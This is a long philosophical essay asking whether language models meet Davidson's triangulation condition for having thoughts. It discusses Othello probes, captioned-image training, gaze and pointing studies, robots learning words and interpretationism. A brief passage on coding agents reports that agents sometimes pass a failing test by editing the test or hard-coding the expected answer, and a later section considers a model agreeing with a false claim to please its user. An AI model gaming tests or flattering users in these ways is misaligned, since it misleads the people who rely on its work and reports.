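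*Emergent World Representations* (2023), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, reports a clearer result from a small model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Using the model's activity, a probe classified squares as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for an untrained model. When the researchers altered the activity to match a different board position, the model mostly predicted moves that were legal in that position. In a follow-up the same year, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a simpler probe works well if it is trained to distinguish "my" pieces from "your" pieces instead of black from white.

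Williams warns against concluding too quickly that a model represents whatever its activity matches. Matching patterns are easy to find, and some are coincidences. The activity might also match a pattern in how people use words, which matches the world. For the match to count as representation, the system has to use it in a way that explains its success at some task. For example, rats have brain cells that are active in particular places, and the connections between these cells correspond to the distances between the places. On some theories, a rat uses this correspondence to plan a short route.

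Li and colleagues' alterations suggest that the Othello model uses its internal board in the way Williams requires. But you can work out an Othello board from the list of moves and the rules, so everything the model needed was in the text. A collection of sentences can't determine where a cow is standing in the way that the moves and rules determine the board.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a simple linear transformation can turn a text model's vectors for words into an image model's vectors for the corresponding things, accurately enough to pick out the right visual concept. The paper presents this as strong evidence that words can have meaning without experience of what they stand for.

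The finding bears on another of Bender and Koller's examples, a system that learns from English text and, separately, from unlabelled photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call this test ridiculous because nothing in the training connects the words with the pictures. If the text and image vectors have a similar structure, the connection may be easier to find than they expected. But if someone has to use words already matched with pictures to find the transformation between the vectors, that person has supplied the connection.

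*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that whether a text-only model grasps meaning depends on how we define meaning. If meaning is only reference, the model lacks it. But Frege distinguished a word's reference from its sense, roughly the way it presents the thing it refers to, and a model's vectors might carry something like sense. This fits the evidence from probes, which is mostly about how words and concepts relate to one another. Carrying something like sense still wouldn't meet Davidson's history requirement.

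Suppose, though, that a text-only model contains an excellent map of the user's town, and a bridge there collapsed this morning. The user has seen the ruins, but the model's map will show the bridge until somebody mentions the collapse or developers retrain the model. The map depends on where the bridge was when people wrote about it. Davidson's judge wanted to see whether "That's a dog" disappears from the screen when the dog leaves the room, and this model would fail a similar test.

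Tracking something also doesn't require anyone else. An old oak's rings are wider for wet years than for dry ones, and a farmer nearby may have kept a diary of the rain. The rings and the diary track the same rainfall, but the oak and the farmer aren't triangulating on it, because the oak doesn't respond to anything the farmer does about the rain. Similarly, a model's internal map could match the user's knowledge of the town even if neither had ever responded to the other's response to a bridge.

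### Can many writers settle what they were all writing about?

Davidson could tell more confidently what a lioness was chasing once he had two lionesses to compare. A model's training text comes from a huge number of writers. Denson suggests that the writers' beliefs still shape the model's output in the aggregate, even though training cuts those beliefs off from particular sentences. One could extend this into a fuller argument, which Denson doesn't give, that agreement among the writers determines which distant cause their words are about.

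A sentence about a cow has many causes besides cows. Its writer may have grown up on a dairy farm, be tired, or have a keyboard with a sticking key. Few other writers share these circumstances, so as we compare more writers, their sentences about cows have fewer causes in common, but cows remain among them. Training favours patterns that help predict text by many writers, so causes they share should affect the model's weights more than causes peculiar to one writer.

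Statistics offers some support for this. In 1907 Francis Galton reported on a competition at a livestock fair, in which nearly 800 people guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The guesses varied widely, but the median was within 1 per cent of the true weight. If *n* people make independent errors of typical size *s*, with no tendency to guess too high or too low, their average will typically be out by *s*/√*n*. For 800 such people, each out by about 50 kilograms, the average will typically be out by less than 2 kilograms. Their errors mostly cancel, so the average depends mainly on the ox's weight.

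The formula works only if the writers' errors are independent, but writers copy one another. If they all learned the same false claim about cows from the same book, adding more writers makes the mistake look better supported. Their sentences also have common causes besides cows, such as the similar pictures they have seen and the sentences by other people they have read. These are like the signal and the studio in Ludwig's television example.

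Agreement among writers isn't enough to settle how far away the common cause is. Writers largely agree that dragons breathe fire and guard treasure, and a model can learn this just as it learns that cows eat grass. But what writers say about dragons comes from earlier stories and pictures, not from any dragon. Writers also say that dragons are imaginary, and only cows appear in vets' reports and milk prices. These differences may well help a model separate words for real things from words for imaginary ones, but only by comparing text with more text.

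A better externalist reply is that the history of "cow" could determine what the word refers to, as with "Peano", even if the model can't tell which of its words trace back to real animals. The dragon example gives no reason to reject this. The argument from agreement among writers therefore supports the claim that a model's words refer more than it supports the claim that the model triangulates.

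The argument from agreement among writers therefore more strongly supports the claim that a model's words refer than the claim that the model triangulates.

Davidson compares triangulation to measuring distance, and his comparison helps show the difference between taking part in triangulation and using its results. Suppose two surveyors on different hills write down the direction of a church tower. Years later, a clerk who has never left the office works out the tower's position from their notebooks. His answer is right because of their two sightings, but he took neither, and the surveyors never knew he existed. Similarly, the people who wrote the training text looked at things like cows together and corrected one another about them. Training recorded some of the results, but the model wasn't at a corner of any of those triangles, however many the record contains.

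Denson describes people as the model's "exteriorized senses", which suggests that the model could occupy a corner of Davidson's triangle after all. If the people who wrote its training text served as its eyes, then it has in a way seen cows, and the user could be the second creature. But eyes keep working when the scene changes, whereas the writers' reports stopped when developers collected the text. The user can tell the model what is in the field today, but he would then be both its eyes and the second creature, and the model would again have no access to the cow except through him.

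### The text on the screen

Text is one kind of thing that a text-only model and its user can both respond to. Suppose the user pastes in a paragraph and asks for its weakest sentence. The model picks one, and the user says, "No, the one after that is worse." The paragraph causes both the model's choice and the user's objection. The user reads it on a screen, and the model receives it as tokens made from the stored characters, so neither depends on the other to report what it contains. They also respond to each other's responses to it. This exchange is much closer to the case of the parent and child at the fence than any conversation between the model and its user about a cow.

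Some of what people say about text is also easy to check against the text itself, because training text can contain both an expression and the thing it is about. It can contain a word and its spelling, a game of Othello and its list of moves, or a program and its output, but not a physical object such as a cow. Bender and Koller imagine a model that has learned from all the well-formed Java code on a public website and then has to run a program. They think it would fail, because the code alone doesn't show what programs do when they run. But training text can also include tests like the ones they mention, which contain both a program and its output.

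Even so, sharing an object isn't enough, because Davidson also requires the two parties to find the same things similar. Suppose the user asks how many times the letter "s" occurs in "metaphysics". He sees eleven letters and counts two. GPT-4 receives three numbers, which stand for the tokens "met", "aph" and "ysics". Both occurrences of "s" are in the last token, and its number doesn't show how it is spelled. The model may still answer correctly, since it could have learned the spelling from other text. But the user is responding to letters, and the model is responding to tokens and whatever it has learned about them.

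The grouping problem also arises with numbers. Millière and Buckner report that GPT-3 handles "940" as one token but splits "941" into "9" and "41". The user sees neighbouring numbers that differ in a single digit, while the model receives different kinds of input. Millière and Buckner think this explains much of why models can struggle with arithmetic on longer numbers. The user and the model have the same string in common, but it isn't obvious that they respond to the same aspects of it.

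A conversation can sometimes fix this. The user can type the word with a space between the letters, so that each letter usually becomes its own token, or ask the model to write it out that way before counting. Both then have the same units, and either can point to a letter the other has missed. This looks like the kind of agreement Verheggen thinks speakers must reach by communicating. The user is still at a disadvantage because he can't see the tokens, whereas a parent who wonders why a child called a horse a cow can at least look at the horse from where the child is standing.

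At best, the shared text would give the model and its user a common cause for thoughts about letters, sentences and programs. Davidson would add that nobody has such thoughts without many others, including some about the people who write and read. Users also seldom care about text for its own sake. The man at the fence typed "cow" because an animal was staring at him, and he would expect a reply about the animal rather than the word.

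## Do images, software tools and robot bodies supply the shared world?

Most leading systems of 2026 accept pictures as well as text, so the man at the fence can send a photograph of the animal with his message. If he writes "There's a cow staring at me" and the picture shows a horse, the model can reply that it looks like a horse, and he can look at the animal again and notice the mane. Unlike his message, the photograph doesn't depend on what he believes the animal is, although he chose where to point the camera.

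Many systems also write and run software, and some control robots. All of this gives a model something to respond to besides what people tell it, but Davidson's condition also requires two parties to respond to each other.

### Learning words from captioned pictures

A model learns to connect words with pictures from images that people have captioned. One method, which OpenAI used for its model CLIP in 2021, needs two networks. One turns a picture into a vector, and the other does the same for a caption. Suppose the developers take four pictures with their four captions. For each picture, training raises the probability of matching it with its own caption:

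p(caption i | picture i) = exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)

sᵢⱼ is a score for how similar picture i's vector is to caption j's, and Σⱼ is the sum over the four captions. If a picture of a cow scores 2 with its own caption and 0 with the others, the probability is about 0.71. If all four scores are equal, the probability is 0.25. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to increase this probability. In practice, developers use thousands of pairs at a time.

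When a chatbot takes images, the software usually cuts each picture into patches, turns the patches into vectors and puts the vectors in the context with the text. The model then learns to predict the caption one token at a time. The training formula is the same as for a text-only model, except that each prediction also depends on the picture. The vectors for a photograph of a cow come from light that the cow reflected.

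A person and a model respond to the same picture, and training moves the model's response towards the person's. This resembles a parent teaching a child, but the parent at the fence responds to the animal and the child at once. The captioner responds to the animal, or at least to its picture, but never sees the model's response. A rater in preference training responds to the model but not to the animal.

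Psychologists call what the parent and child have "joint attention". According to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), this means that both attend to the same object and each knows that the other does, and children need it to learn their first words. Caregivers help by naming what the child is already holding or looking at, but nobody does this for a model. A photograph captioned "Daisy's last summer" may show a cow, a gate and a bucket, and a model could learn which part of the picture the name refers to only by comparing the caption with many others.

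Models learn a good deal in this way. The psychologists Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide found in 1999 that people who hear "The boy will eat" look towards the cake in a picture before the speaker mentions it. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) reports a similar preference in CLIP, measured by which parts of a picture most affect how it matches the picture to text. The paper presents this as a proof of concept and suggests that correlations in the training data could produce the effect. Davidson requires the parties to a triangle to find the same things similar, and such correlations might make a model enough like us to meet that requirement.

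Captions still don't settle how far away the common cause is. Many captioners have seen only the picture, so the nearest thing that both they and the model respond to is the picture, not the cow in it. They are like Ludwig's two people watching the news on television. People have also captioned many pictures of dragons, and in those cases there is no dragon to be the common cause.

### Following a gaze or a pointing finger

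When a user sends a picture and discusses it with a model, each can react to what the other says. But they have to be responding to the same part of the scene. People usually make sure of this by pointing and watching each other's eyes.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, photographed a person looking at one of several objects on a table and asked models which object the person was looking at. GPT-5.2 was right 64 per cent of the time with two objects and 31 per cent with four, where guessing would give 25. People scored 94 and 76 per cent on an earlier set of photographs that was about as hard. In some pictures the person's head faced one object while their eyes were on another, and GPT-5.2 answered according to the head's direction, as if the eyes made no difference.

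The researchers told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning, which may have made the models less accurate. Blurring of the eyes in the pictures can't be the whole explanation, because people saw the pictures at the same low resolution. Zhang and colleagues think the main cause is that clear views of people's eyes are rare in the training data. When they trained a specialised gaze model on some of their own photographs, its accuracy on pictures where the head and eyes pointed in different directions rose from about 16 to 34 per cent.

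In *Eyes on VLM*, Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026) let models reason before marking the spot a person in a picture was looking at. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got the direction wrong by 16.4 degrees on average and ChatGPT-5.4-Thinking by 22.4, compared with 11 degrees for a human judge on a larger set of the same pictures. The test may overstate the models' ability, because the pictures came from the internet, where the direction of the head is often enough to show where someone is looking.

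Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell if two people in a scene were attending to the same thing, as Davidson's triangulation requires. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of real cases a system finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Out of a perfect score of 1, Gemini scored 0.73 and ChatGPT 0.72. But half of the test scenes showed shared attention, so a program that always answered yes would score 0.67. The models were much better at telling whether two people were looking at each other, with scores of 0.85 and 0.88.

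Models have similar trouble with pointing. In *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked questions about "this" or "that thing over there", using pictures taken from the pointing person's viewpoint, as smart glasses would take them. People scored 95.9 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model without special training, scored 62.7 per cent, and random answers scored 30.2 per cent. Models often chose whatever was closest to the fingertip in the picture, or something eye-catching elsewhere. In one case a user pointed at a white jacket, but the finger appeared nearer to a brown one, and both models tested without special training got it wrong. After training on computer-generated scenes, a smaller model's score on real photographs rose from 58 to 72 per cent.

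All these models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. The models improved after a little suitable training, which suggests that they lacked practice rather than the ability to learn. Still, if the user is responding to the white jacket and the model to the brown one, what they say about "this" has no common cause, even if the model's reply sounds sensible.

Training can also take account of where a listener looks. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), models learned to describe things in pictures so that a listener could pick them out. Their descriptions were better when they learned from estimates of the listener's visual search as well as from whether the listener chose the right thing. A captioner never provides this feedback, because it depends on what the model itself has said about the picture. But the gaze is only estimated, and no actual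 person has to be trying to understand the descriptions.

### Describing the same baskets four times

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether partners get better at talking about the same things. One partner, the director, saw twelve pictures of baskets in a certain order and described them in text messages. The other had to pick the same twelve from a set of sixteen and put them in that order, and could ask questions. Each pair did this four times with the same baskets in different orders.

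Pairs of people started at 80 per cent accuracy and finished above 90, while using fewer words, such as "scary rodent" for one basket. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85 per cent and then fell by about 15 points a round. The model sometimes lost track of the order, and it kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked. Some people asked it to clarify, got nowhere and gave up. When a person described the baskets to GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than for any other pairing and didn't improve. When two copies of GPT-5.2 were paired, accuracy fell from 92.2 to 76.6 per cent.

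The fall in accuracy overstates the problem, because losing one's place in a list is different from failing to see what a partner means. The researchers also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning so that it would reply quickly. In a handful of games with reasoning switched on, two copies of the model stayed at roughly the same high level but didn't steadily improve. Zeng and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which pairs of models became more accurate over 50 rounds of describing abstract shapes, while pairs of one person and one model did badly. Models may therefore be able to agree on words with each other. This wouldn't satisfy Davidson by itself, because he thought a machine's thinking had to be intelligible to a human interpreter.

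### A person, a coding agent and a failing test

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run programs. Suppose a developer and an agent are working on a program that adds up a dairy farm's daily milk records:

1. They run a test that expects the program to find 31 days in March. It finds 30. The developer sees the failure on her screen, and the agent receives the same output as text.
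2. The agent says that the program stops a day early.
3. The developer disagrees. The clocks go forward in March, so the month has 743 hours instead of 744. She suspects that the program divides the hours by 24 and drops the remainder.
4. The agent suggests testing January, which also has 31 days but no clock change. If the program always stops a day early, January will fail too.
5. January passes. The agent withdraws its explanation, changes the program so that it counts dates instead of hours, and runs the March test again. This time it passes.

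The agent and the developer could each run the test alone, so neither relies on the other to report the result. They also respond to each other's responses, because January is worth testing only because of the developer's objection. Unlike a model that a checker rewards during training, the agent has somebody to disagree with. Neither the agent nor the developer can settle the matter just by choosing an answer, whereas Verheggen thought a lone blackberry picker could.

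Davidson wanted the judge of a machine to know how its answers depend on "mutually observed events, changes, and objects". A failing test is an event that the developer and the agent both observe. In another essay in the same book, he writes that a belief is a belief that a dog is present partly because it strengthens and weakens as dogs come and go. The agent's statement that the test fails depends on the failure in a similar way. Davidson didn't require the machine and the judge to have the same sense organs, so it shouldn't matter that the developer reads the output and the agent receives tokens.

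Nothing in these essays clearly rules out files and test results as shared objects, since Davidson wanted a humanlike body only as a means to sharing things and communicating about them. One could object that he had solid things in mind. Marcia Cavell's introduction to the book describes his shared world as one of objects "in a common time and space". A file is a physical pattern on a disk, but it can have copies on many machines, and a test can pass on one machine and fail on another. If the developer and the agent were running different copies, they might have no single event to disagree about. But they could find this out and fix it, just as two people can discover they have been reading different editions of a newspaper.

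The distance problem also has a practical version here. The agent might be responding to the mistake in the program or only to the word "failed" in the output, and what it does next helps us tell which. It could remove the failure by editing the test to expect 30, or by making the program answer 31 whenever the month is March. Coding agents do sometimes cheat in this way. If the agent does this, the developer can inspect the change and object that the program is still wrong. If the agent then corrects the program, that is some evidence that they were both talking about the mistake.

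But the agent and the developer share very little beyond the software. Running it can show whether the program counts 31 days, but not what a cow is or why anyone would want to measure milk. On Davidson's view, having beliefs about milk records requires many beliefs about things like these, and the agent's words for them still come from its training.

### Robots that learn words from people

In the 1990s the Belgian computer scientist Luc Steels began building something like Davidson's triangle to study how a shared vocabulary could arise. In his Talking Heads experiment, which started in 1999, software agents looked through movable cameras at coloured shapes on a whiteboard. In each naming game, one agent chose a shape and produced a word for it, inventing one if necessary. The other agent guessed which shape the word referred to. If the guess was wrong, the first agent indicated the right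 shape, and both adjusted the links between their words and the features they could detect. After many games, the agents shared words that nobody had programmed.

The grouping problem came up in these games. One agent might link a word with red shapes and another with shapes on the left. They would understand each other until a red shape appeared on the right, and then the failed guess would lead them to adjust. The agents therefore share a common cause, and each has a partner that responds to it. But they couldn't tell each other that a shape wasn't red, so their exchanges fall between those of Davidson's monkeys and a conversation.

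Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, give a mathematical account of how two parties with different sensory experiences could come to share a word. Each forms categories privately. Because both are attending to the same object, exchanging words about it can align their categories, as the paper's simulations and image experiments illustrate. This partly answers Ludwig's worry about thinkers who find different things similar. But the account assumes a common object, so it can't explain what makes that object the one both parties are responding to.

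Other researchers put a person in the triangle. Steels and Frédéric Kaplan taught Sony's robot dog AIBO words such as "ball" by showing it things and correcting it. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (2025) describes a robot from 2002 that learned "red" and "ball" by connecting speech with what it saw. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025), which reissues work from 2012, describes an agent that learned several kinds of words from an instructor in a setting they shared. The agent linked "red" and "large" with what it could perceive, "right of" with how objects line up, and "move" with picking something up and putting it down. It needed very few examples of each word, learned while it was working, and used words it already knew to learn more. This demonstration doesn't show how large a vocabulary the method could support.

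That agent is closer than any chatbot to Davidson's child learning "table", but it knew only a few words. Recent robots have much larger vocabularies because developers usually start with a model already trained on text and captioned pictures, then train it to produce movements. *Hi Robot* (Lucy Xiaoyang Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot of this kind that can change what it is doing when somebody tells it "that's not trash". Like "no, that's a horse", the remark corrects the robot about an object that both it and the speaker can perceive. But the robot already had the word "trash", and the correction affects the current task without changing the model's weights.

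### Does it help to say that triangulation comes in degrees?

Each of these systems meets part of Davidson's condition. Ryan Quandt's *AI in society* (*Frontiers in Physics*, 2022) suggests describing such cases in terms of "convergent cause". A person and a machine have a convergent cause when each responds to an object and also to the other's response to it. Convergence comes in degrees, so we can ask how far a team of people and machines has converged without first deciding whether the machine is intelligent.

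Quandt begins with a robot vacuum cleaner, which responds to dirt but can't tell soil from crumbs or fur, so we have no reason to think it intends to pick up one rather than another. For complete convergence, a machine would have to respond to a person's response to an object, and the person would have to notice this and act on it. Quandt sees a reason to regard AI systems as "solitaires", which respond to a person or to an object but not to the object in light of the person's response. This describes a model learning from captions well, but it doesn't fit the coding agent, which treated the March failure differently once the developer had mentioned the clocks.

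Quandt proposes testing for convergence by how far people see a machine as acting intentionally. This might work for long tasks with a definite result. In the basket experiment, people rated their human partners 77 per cent humanlike on average and GPT-5.2 13 per cent, which fits how badly the games with it went. The test works less well for casual conversation, where people credited even ELIZA with understanding.

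A high degree of convergence also doesn't guarantee a high degree of thought. A shepherd and a sheepdog constantly respond to each other and to the same flock, and they work together more smoothly than most people do with a chatbot, but Davidson would still say that the dog has no beliefs. Quandt keeps Davidson's threshold between primitive triangulation and triangulation with language, so his scale measures progress towards that threshold and can't replace it. He claims that triangulation with language is sufficient for thought, but says he hasn't shown that it is necessary. His argument therefore doesn't rule out that a machine could think without reaching full convergence.

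### Senses that come late

Someone could grant that a model now shares pictures, files or a room with people and still object that it has the wrong history, because it learned to use "cow" from text and the pictures came later. On this view, it is like Davidson's computer that an engineer fitted with a camera yesterday.

Davidson's texts give little support to an objection about the order, since he required direct exposures at some point but not before everything else. Even Swampman needs only time to acquire a history. A model that has learned from photographs is also not much like that computer, because its ability to recognise dogs depends on many pictures that actual dogs helped to cause. It also depends on captioners who knew which animals were dogs, but a child relies on its parents in the same way. Many children learn "lion" from a picture book, and we don't doubt that they can have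 beliefs about lions.

These children had already learned other words among people and things, so a model would need more from its late exposures than the children need from the picture book. Those exposures would also have to include people who respond to the model. During training, when its weights can change, a model usually has nobody who both looks at the thing in question and responds to the model. It may have such a person when it is in use, but its weights stay fixed then.

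Developers could change this by training a model on records of its own exchanges. The developer's objection about March and the result for January would then affect how the model later deals with clock changes, much as a parent's corrections affect what a child later calls a horse. A different model trained on the same records would be more like the clerk who works out the church tower's position from other people's notebooks.

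## If a model can be interpreted, does it still need to triangulate?

Davidson also held that to have thoughts is to be interpretable as having them. Philosophers call views of this kind interpretationism, and some of them use the idea without triangulation to argue that chatbots think:

1. A system has beliefs and desires if crediting it with them makes the best sense of what it does.
2. Crediting some chatbots with beliefs and desires makes the best sense of what they do.
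3. So those chatbots have beliefs and desires.

The argument doesn't mention a second creature or a shared world, so even a text-only model could qualify.

Davidson wouldn't have accepted the argument from interpretability in this form. As *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains, he relied on triangulation to determine which of a belief's many causes it is about. Verheggen likewise thinks triangulation was meant to supplement Davidson's early work on interpretation, not replace it. Anyone who relies on interpretability alone therefore needs another explanation of what makes a model's belief a belief about cows.

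### Starting from the appearance of a mind

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) begins with an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. If you had written to a pen-pal all your life, you wouldn't need to see him to conclude that he had a mind. It would be arbitrary to abandon that conclusion just because he turned out to be a machine. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that if a system seems to have a mind, we should accept that it has one unless we find a reason not to. They mention radical interpretation as one way to defend this inference.

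The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further, according to Millière and Buckner (2026) in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. When we say that chatbots answer questions, we mean it literally, and answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions. Cappelen and Dever therefore think that whatever justifies us in saying that a chatbot answers questions also justifies us in saying that it has beliefs and intentions.

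One reason to withdraw the credit would be unreliability. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, he probably doesn't understand arithmetic. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that failures can have other causes, in people as well as in models. Many people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark say "two", although they know it was Noah's ark.

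Another reason would be that the system has the wrong sort of past, as Davidson's history requirement implies. Grzankowski and colleagues say that anyone who argues this way must show that the missing history is necessary, and they doubt that anyone can do so without contentious assumptions. Ludwig and Montminy's objections suggest that Davidson hasn't shown this. But he could fairly answer that the pen-pal example is persuasive partly because we imagine somebody who has met people and things, and that a machine's good answers may depend on somebody else's thought.

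Grzankowski and colleagues suggest only that models may have beliefs in a lean sense, which they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A lean belief is an internal state that has a certain content and plays the causal role we expect of a belief. They think a lean belief would still be genuinely mental, even though human beliefs may involve much more, such as self-awareness. This helps with Davidson's demand that a believer have the concept of belief, because a lean believer might not need it, but it doesn't help with his question about causes, since even a lean belief that cows eat grass has to be about cows.

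### Does a model act on what it represents?

To assess whether chatbots have minds, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether chatbots have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence for the representations, but that the question of stable dispositions is open.

On representation, they take five conditions from existing theories and argue that models meet all of them. A model's internal states should carry information about the world, affect what the model does, support sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. The Othello model is one of their main examples. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves. When researchers left all the games that began with one of those moves out of the training data, the model did just as well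 on those games as on the rest, so it had learned more than a list of positions.

One objection is that cows don't directly cause a text-only model's states. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cows cause text about cows, which in turn causes the states. They add that a state can represent something that didn't cause it. For example, a falling barometer represents a coming storm, but the storm doesn't make it fall. A drop in air pressure causes both. This is a good reply to the claim that a model's states can't represent cows. But a barometer represents a storm without believing that one is coming, so Goldstein and Levinstein also need to look at what models do.

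For an interpretationist, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. A system whose behaviour was too disorganised to promote any goal would have neither beliefs nor desires, however accurately it represented the world internally. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think producing only text rules out having goals, since we can imagine a person who acts only by writing and still has beliefs and desires.

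They cite experiments in which models played the Ultimatum Game. A proposer suggests how to divide some money, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. GPT-3 tended to make more generous offers after a turn as the responder. GPT-4's offers didn't change, but it tended to ask for less as the responder after it had been the proposer. Coding agents provide better evidence that a model can be interpreted, because they divide a task into parts, run tests and try again when a plan fails. We can readily explain this behavior by what an agent believes about the program and what it wants the program to do.

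But Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt. The user sets the agent's goal, and an agent without lasting memory starts each session from nothing. Its behaviour may also come from a mix of tendencies from its training, its developers' instructions and the user's request, rather than from a single set of goals. They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat, because if a small change in wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to say what it was trying to achieve.

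### Should a model's answers be consistent?

Charity requires an interpreter to find a speaker's beliefs largely consistent. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model should be held to this standard at all. The standards of rationality apply to a person, who is irrational if they hold contradictory beliefs, but not to a toaster.

They argue that the standards don't generally apply to a model trained only to predict text. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are a chef when you aren't. The internal states of a purely predictive model are defective only if they make it predict the text badly. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, but the model learns from text that is full of them, so a model that learned the text accurately may well contradict itself.

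Preference training can change this if it rewards true answers. The model's states then have the function of helping it say what is true, and two contradictory states can't both serve that function. Hofweber and colleagues think that a camera, or training text that developers chose for its truth, could have the same effect.

They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something, which philosophers call its credence. To find its credence in a claim p, we ask, "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities it gives to every way of agreeing, as(p), and every way of disagreeing, ds(p). Then:

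cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Let p be the false claim that cows have upper front teeth. Suppose the model has a 0.2 probability of agreeing with p, a 0.6 probability of disagreeing and a 0.2 probability of avoiding the question. Its credence in p is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25.

If the model is coherent, its credence that cows lack these teeth should be 0.75. Suppose it is only 0.5. We can measure how far the two credences are from the truth by subtracting each from 1 if its claim is true, or from 0 if it is false, squaring the results and adding them. The total is about 0.31 if cows lack the teeth and 0.81 if they have them. A coherent pair of credences, 0.375 that cows have the teeth and 0.625 that they lack them, would give lower totals in both cases, 0.28 and 0.78. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative that is closer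 to the truth whatever the facts are. A system that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent.

This argument explains why we might hold a chatbot to standards that don't apply to a purely predictive model. But Hofweber and colleagues assume that the model's states represent the world, so their argument can't show that a state is about cows. They also acknowledge that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Davidson, moreover, required a believer to understand that it might be wrong, and a system can have the function of getting things right without that understanding, as a thermometer does.

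A believer must also be able to change its mind. Hofweber and colleagues say that the usual standards for revising beliefs don't yet apply to language models, because it isn't clear what would count as evidence for a model. Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic. They point out that a model answers better when its context includes examples, and suggest that the beliefs active in a conversation can respond to evidence even though those stored in the weights stay fixed. In a text-only model, though, all of that evidence would be more text.

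### One question, three answers

Suppose a user asks a model, "Do cows have upper front teeth?" and gets the answer "No." In a new conversation he asks, "Cows have upper front teeth, don't they?" and gets the answer "Yes." In a third, he tells the model to speak as Buttercup, a talking cow in a picture book, and asks the first question again. The reply, in Buttercup's voice, is that she has upper front teeth.

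An interpreter could make sense of these answers in several ways:

| Interpretation | What it attributes to the model | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model was playing a part as Buttercup | One belief, that cows lack these teeth | It also says yes when nobody has asked it to play a part |
| It said yes to please the user | The same belief, and a desire to agree with him | It still says yes when he asks it to correct his mistakes |
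| Each conversation has its own believer | A different belief in each believer | The answer conflicts with the rest of the same conversation |
| The model has no belief about cows' teeth | Nothing | It keeps to one answer under many wordings and uses it to answer other questions |

Charity works well for the Buttercup story. Nobody thinks that an actor who plays a murderer believes he has killed someone. If the user leaves the story and asks what an illustrator should draw in a veterinary textbook, the model may describe the hard pad. It would then be reasonable to say that it believed all along that cows lack upper front teeth, because this interpretation predicted the answer and the model could have answered differently.

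The answer to "don't they?" is harder to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that different answers might come from one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that the model may sometimes say what it doesn't believe. We can test this by telling the model that the user will be pleased only if it corrects him. If it then says no, that supports the suggestion. If it says yes, we could explain that by crediting it with a further desire, and explain the next exception with another. But then we would be protecting our claim about what the model believes from the evidence, and the model's answers would no longer support that claim.

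Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The trouble is that this removes the contradiction in every case. If a coin had "yes" on one side and "no" on the other, we could say that each toss creates a new believer, who holds one belief about cows' teeth and then disappears. No series of tosses could refute this, so by being charitable in this way we would attribute beliefs to a coin that obviously has none.

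A conversation can give us more evidence than a toss. Suppose the model has said that cows have upper front teeth, and the user asks how they graze. If it says that they bite off the grass between their upper and lower front teeth, its answers are consistent, and we have some reason to think that this conversation has a believer who is wrong about cows. If it says that they press the grass against a hard pad because they have no upper front teeth, even a believer that exists only for this conversation is already inconsistent. Davidson's holism requires such further answers, since nothing can have a belief about teeth without many other beliefs.

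People's answers also change with the wording, as the question about Moses shows. We still say they know it was Noah, because most correct themselves as soon as somebody points out the mistake, and we should test models the same way.

Hofweber and colleagues' formula doesn't settle which of these interpretations is right. It gives a single number only because it always uses the wording "Is it the case that p?". They say that it measures only "revealed belief" and wouldn't work for a model that can lie. They also point out that a model may contradict itself either because it failed to be coherent or because it successfully learned from incoherent text. Its training text probably includes both veterinary manuals and stories about grinning cows. To separate the two explanations, they propose training models on text whose consistency researchers control. Their related experiments suggest that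 a model's probabilities follow the amount of contradiction in such text.

### The step we skip

All four interpretations take for granted that "cow" means cow and "no" means no. *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas) explains that charity lets Davidson's interpreter hold a speaker's beliefs constant while she works out what his words mean. With a chatbot, we instead assume we know what its words mean, because they look like English, and use those meanings to work out what it believes.

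Suppose a linguist who knows no English has to interpret a text-only model through a terminal. *Davidson's Philosophy of Language of the Field Linguist* explains that a radical interpreter can't use dictionaries or bilingual speakers. The linguist can type strings copied from the model's earlier replies and see how it responds. In time she might work out which string serves as "not" and which as "and", because words like these affect which sentences go together. But only other sentences ever prompt the model's sentences, so she has no object or event to connect with the word "cow".

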